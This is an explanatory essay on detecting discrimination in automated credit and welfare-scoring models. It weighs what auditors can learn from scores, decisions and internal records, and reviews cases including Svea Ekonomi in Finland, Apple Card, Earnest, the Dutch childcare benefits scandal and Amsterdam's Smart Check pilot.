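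Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared the groups only among people who earned more than $50,000. On the older data the gap was 7.5 points, and an auditor with access to the decisions detected it in four of 20 runs. Access to scores did not help. In lending, the equivalent comparison is among people who would have repaid, and it would be harder still because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

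Scores have a clearer advantage over decisions when an auditor tests single applicants. Suppose a lender adds 0.8 to the log-odds of anyone from certain postcodes and refuses people with a risk above 10%. If an applicant's risk would otherwise be 8.7%, the penalty raises it to 17.5% and the lender refuses her. An auditor who resubmitted her file with an unpenalised postcode would see the decision change. If another applicant's risk would otherwise be 2%, the penalty raises it to 4.3%. The lender approves him with either postcode, so an auditor could detect the penalty only from his scores, even though it may increase his interest rate.

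*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) turns this idea into an audit procedure. The auditor scores each applicant twice, the second time with protected traits and known proxies set to the advantaged group's values, and ranks the decisions by how much the score changed. On the older census data, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the people whom the protected inputs had harmed. That result is weaker than it sounds because Barach counts people as harmed if the same swap reverses their rejection. The swap also misses any proxy the auditor did not list, including combinations of inputs.

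### The dispute over access

An auditor needs repayment records to check calibration by group, and development files to learn whether the lender rejected a fairer model. Firms resist sharing these, citing trade secrecy, privacy and cost.

The worry about trade secrets is reasonable when outsiders can see exact scores. A competitor could then recover the three-input credit formula in the first example by submitting only four files. A file with zero for every input gives a z of −4.0, and adding one late payment gives −3.0, so a late payment adds 1.0. Decisions reveal much less than scores, and a boosted-tree model would take far more queries to copy.

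But this is an argument against giving scores to the public, not to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. Upstart's monitor published its findings while keeping the company's measure of error secret. Similarly, in disputes over explanations, the EU's Court of Justice lets a data protection authority or a court see information that the applicant may not see. Secrecy can also make it harder for a lender to defend itself. For instance, the platform that Coots and colleagues audited can hardly rebut the calibration errors they reported while it keeps its risk scores secret.

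Privacy is a harder problem because a full audit combines people's debts and repayments with their race or sex. Removing names and addresses would protect people's privacy, but BISG needs both to estimate race. The lender could estimate race before removing them, but the auditor would have to trust it to do so correctly. More generally, an audited firm can influence what an auditor sees, so she needs a way to check that the records are complete.

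Auditing with full access also takes a lot of work, and sometimes the audited firm cannot grant that access. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on published audits alone. Most employers that use hiring tools lease them, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. New York City can regulate employers within its borders but not a vendor based elsewhere.

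A regulator could limit these costs by asking for decisions and prices first, and for full records only if it found a gap. This approach could miss violations that leave almost no gap in decisions or prices, such as the overcharging of women that Coots and colleagues could find only with repayment records.

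## How known violations came to light

The access an investigator needs depends partly on how obvious the violation is. The finance company Svea Ekonomi scored applicants in Finland partly by sex and mother tongue, as anyone who read its list of inputs could have seen. Applicants could not read the list, and the practice came to light because one of them kept asking questions.

### One complaint in Finland

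In July 2015 Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults on record. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to justify its decision, then said it had relied on a statistical credit rating. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

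The company had not asked about his income. Its scoring system looked up how common bad credit records were among people of his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, and awarded points accordingly. In an invented example, women get 20 points and men 15, Swedish speakers get 20 and Finnish speakers 15, and this man gets 12 each for his age and his district. He scores 54 and fails if the pass mark is 58. If he were a woman or a Swedish speaker, he would score 59 and pass. In the real case, too, either change would have got him the credit.

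That comparison was strong evidence and needed only one file. It also exposed a pattern, because anyone with a clean record and the same four traits would presumably have got the same score.

On 21 March 2018 the tribunal found that the company had discriminated on several grounds at once. It prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company carried on. The company announced an appeal but never filed one. The tribunal treated each input differently:

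- Sex was unacceptable without exception, as FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, summarises the decision.
- It found the use of mother tongue particularly reprehensible, because it divided applicants along ethnic lines.
- Age could be acceptable, but mainly in assessing young people.
- The company had not shown that living in a certain area told it anything about one resident's ability to repay.

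The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that this meant examining the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets, and not deciding solely from other people's behaviour. Read broadly, this reasoning would threaten every scoring model, since they all use other borrowers' records to assess a new applicant. Under FIN-FSA's milder view, banks may use statistical methods as a supplement if the result does not discriminate.

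Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) use the case in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* to illustrate a test they call conditional estimation parity. A model passes if its errors do not differ between protected groups among people who are alike in legitimate respects, such as income and debt. They conclude that Svea's model failed because it ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently even after allowing for other variables. But a difference in scores does not establish a difference in errors. If Finnish speakers defaulted more often, as the population statistics implied, their lower scores may have been accurate on average. The tribunal's objection to using language did not depend on the scores being wrong.

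It is unclear what checks Svea had made beforehand. After the decision, its country manager insisted that no outside body should be able to define a lender's credit criteria, so the company probably knew which inputs it used and considered them acceptable. A review of inputs will not flag the use of sex if the reviewer has no objection to it.

A separate complaint to the data protection authorities exposed another rule, a fixed upper age limit at Svea Ekonomi. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that the ombudsman found the limit unacceptable because age alone does not show whether someone can or will pay. The company also had to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the person who complained.

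### The Apple Card accusation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the accusation and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

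The department's investigators had access to far more information than the couples did. They read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. The regression showed that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, and the bank could name the factors behind its decision for each person who had complained.

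A married couple turned out to be a poor matched pair, because one spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards while the other had a single card. The simple credit formula from the first example contains no term for sex. It gives an estimated default risk of 0.5% for a husband with 15 years of credit history who uses 10% of his limit, and 3.2% for a wife with three years of history who uses 60% of hers, even if the two share every bank account.

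The investigation is good evidence against the accusation of disparate treatment, but weaker evidence that the model estimated women's risk correctly. The New York State Department of Financial Services says its analysis compared applicants with equivalent credit characteristics. Coots and colleagues pointed out that a model that is not given applicants' sex will tend to pass such a comparison even if it overestimates women's risk. The department did not publish its coefficients or its list of controls. By March 2021 it could have compared more than a year of repayments by men and women whom the bank had considered equally risky, but the report describes no such test.

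The department did fault the bank's treatment of customers. Customer service staff could not explain credit limits, and cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. Neither failing broke a discrimination law, and federal law required reasons only for refusals, not for low limits. The bank dropped the waiting period and later launched a programme to help refused applicants improve their credit. More than 70,000 people joined it.

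The accusation may only have changed when the investigation happened. The department regularly conducts fair lending examinations of every bank the state charters, including Goldman Sachs's, so its examiners might have reviewed the Apple Card model anyway.

### Records inside a student lender

On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation, contains the allegations. Earnest denies all of them, and no court has ruled on them.

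Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing loans included the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from the applicant's college defaulted. Two graduates with the same salary and debts could get different scores because borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The state alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to receive lower scores. The rate is obviously related to repayment, so a reviewer checking inputs against a list of plausible predictors might well have approved it. Similar concerns about education data led to the Upstart monitorship, but the monitor found no close proxies for race.

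A second allegation is that, until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card (US permanent residence) before assessing whether they could repay. A test of the scores alone would have missed these applicants because the model never scored them.

According to the state, human judgment made the problem worse. Written policy required senior approval for exceptions to the model, but in practice underwriters could override both approvals and prices until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter might, for example, give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate these decisions, which would have carried the underwriters' inconsistencies into the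 model.

Refusal letters could also give the wrong reason. Staff chose reasons from a menu that at times left out some of the educational factors in the models, and if the true reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant who lost points because of her college might therefore have spent months fixing something else.

The state's evidence against Earnest came largely from the company's own policies and internal messages, including chats in which underwriters discussed their biases. The absence of certain documents was especially revealing, because company policy required written certification that every new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one. The state also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

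This case supports the view that records can expose violations if someone outside the firm reads them. The settlement agreement gives little idea of how serious the violations were, because it contains no approval rates or estimates of the racial gap. It also omits what prompted the investigation. Earnest had stopped using the cohort default rate almost eight years before the settlement, possibly because someone at the company noticed the problem or because the input was not useful.

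Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using cohort default rates and school rankings, and test its models and automatic rejection rules every year. It must also keep the inputs, predictions, decisions and prices for each application, and the repayment history of each loan. An examiner would need these records to check calibration by group, and would also have to establish which group each applicant belonged to.

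### Nationality in a Dutch benefits model

The Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of containing errors. Amnesty International's researchers found that the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Officials examined high-scoring applications by hand. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that these officials were not told why the model had chosen a file, so they had little chance of noticing that nationality had contributed.

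The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, mostly from low-income families, of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. In its FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

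Journalists helped expose the tax authorities' use of applicants' nationality. According to Computable, the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* reported jointly on suspected ethnic profiling, and the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was by then looking into at least two indications of it. The authority completed its investigation in July 2020. Under the legal test it applied, the tax authorities could process an applicant's nationality only if their public task required it, and had to do so fairly and without discrimination. The test did not depend on approval rates or risk scores.

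The investigators concluded that officials had broken privacy law for years by collecting data on nationality, including dual nationality, and using it to assess applications and fight fraud. The junior finance minister accepted their conclusions, and the authority later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

The investigation took much longer than planned. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that the tax office had misled his staff several times and had not always told the truth straight away, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. A regulator with legal powers therefore had trouble establishing how an agency used a single data field. An investigator looking for a proxy spread over forty inputs would have a harder task and depend even more on complete records.

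### Amsterdam's pilot

MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*, describes a model that Amsterdam wanted to use to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model, Smart Check, for bias before relying on it. Smart Check used 15 inputs. Its developers left out sex and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode.

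The developers' early tests still found that the model was biased, wrongly flagging people more often if they were not Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the past investigations used to train it, and the gap largely disappeared in further tests. In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on new applications, and this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did not clearly outperform the city's caseworkers, and the city abandoned it after the pilot.

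The early tests support comparing outcomes rather than relying on a list of inputs that shows no obvious problem. The pilot also suggests that a correction that works on old data may not work on new applicants, who may differ from the people officials chose to investigate in the past.

A pilot may also be too small to distinguish a modest gap from chance. Amsterdam could act on what it saw without proving that the model was illegal, because it had not yet committed to using the model.

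### Five cases against five checks

The first four checks in the table are ones the organisation made or could have made itself. The last is an investigation by anyone outside the organisation. The entries for Earnest are based on the state's allegations.

| Case | Input review | Outcome test | Human review | Documentation | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi | Unknown | Unknown | Not tried | Unknown | Found it |
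| Apple Card | Unknown (cleared) | Unknown (cleared) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (cleared) |
| Earnest | Unknown | Not tried | Missed it | Not tried | Found it |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Unknown | Unknown | Missed it | Unknown | Found it |
| Amsterdam | Missed it | Found it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Cleared" means that a check found no violation. Goldman Sachs had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model and prevent disparate impact, and the state's analysis also found no violation. These checks may have been right, but if the model overestimated women's risk, they may have missed a violation.

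The last column covers only violations that became public, so it cannot show how often outside investigators or firms' own checks succeed. Suppose 1,000 lenders each have an unlawful model. Their own tests catch 600 of these, which the lenders quietly replace, and complaints lead investigators to four of the remaining 400. The public record then contains only those four cases, so outsiders appear to have caught every unlawful model and internal tests none. In fact, internal tests caught 60% of the 1,000 models, and outsiders caught 1% of the 400 that remained.

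The cases are unusual in other ways. The Apple Card accusation spread because well-known people made it, and the Dutch scandal became famous because it harmed so many families. Svea and the Dutch tax authorities used traits that an investigator could find in a list of inputs. None of the five cases involves a lender whose model reconstructed race from dozens of ordinary credit variables. Such models may be rare, or people may seldom discover them.

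Settlements also make it uncertain which cases were violations. Earnest may have paid to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, as it maintains, or because it expected to lose. Deciding whether to count its case as a detected violation therefore requires an assumption about whether the state was right.

The Finnish case may not have been isolated. In a statement published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman Kirsi Pimiä said that other lenders were believed to use similar scoring without assessing each applicant's finances. FIN-FSA later reminded all banks that offer consumer credit in Finland to take the tribunal's decision into account.

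In 2025 FIN-FSA reviewed Finland's own credit institutions and a selection of foreign ones, which gives a much better basis for judging ordinary practice than a handful of scandals. *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) reports that some of these lenders had never assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law. It does not give a number, and the findings rest on the lenders' own answers. The unchecked models may still have been lawful, but seven years after the Svea decision the lenders using them could not know whether they were.
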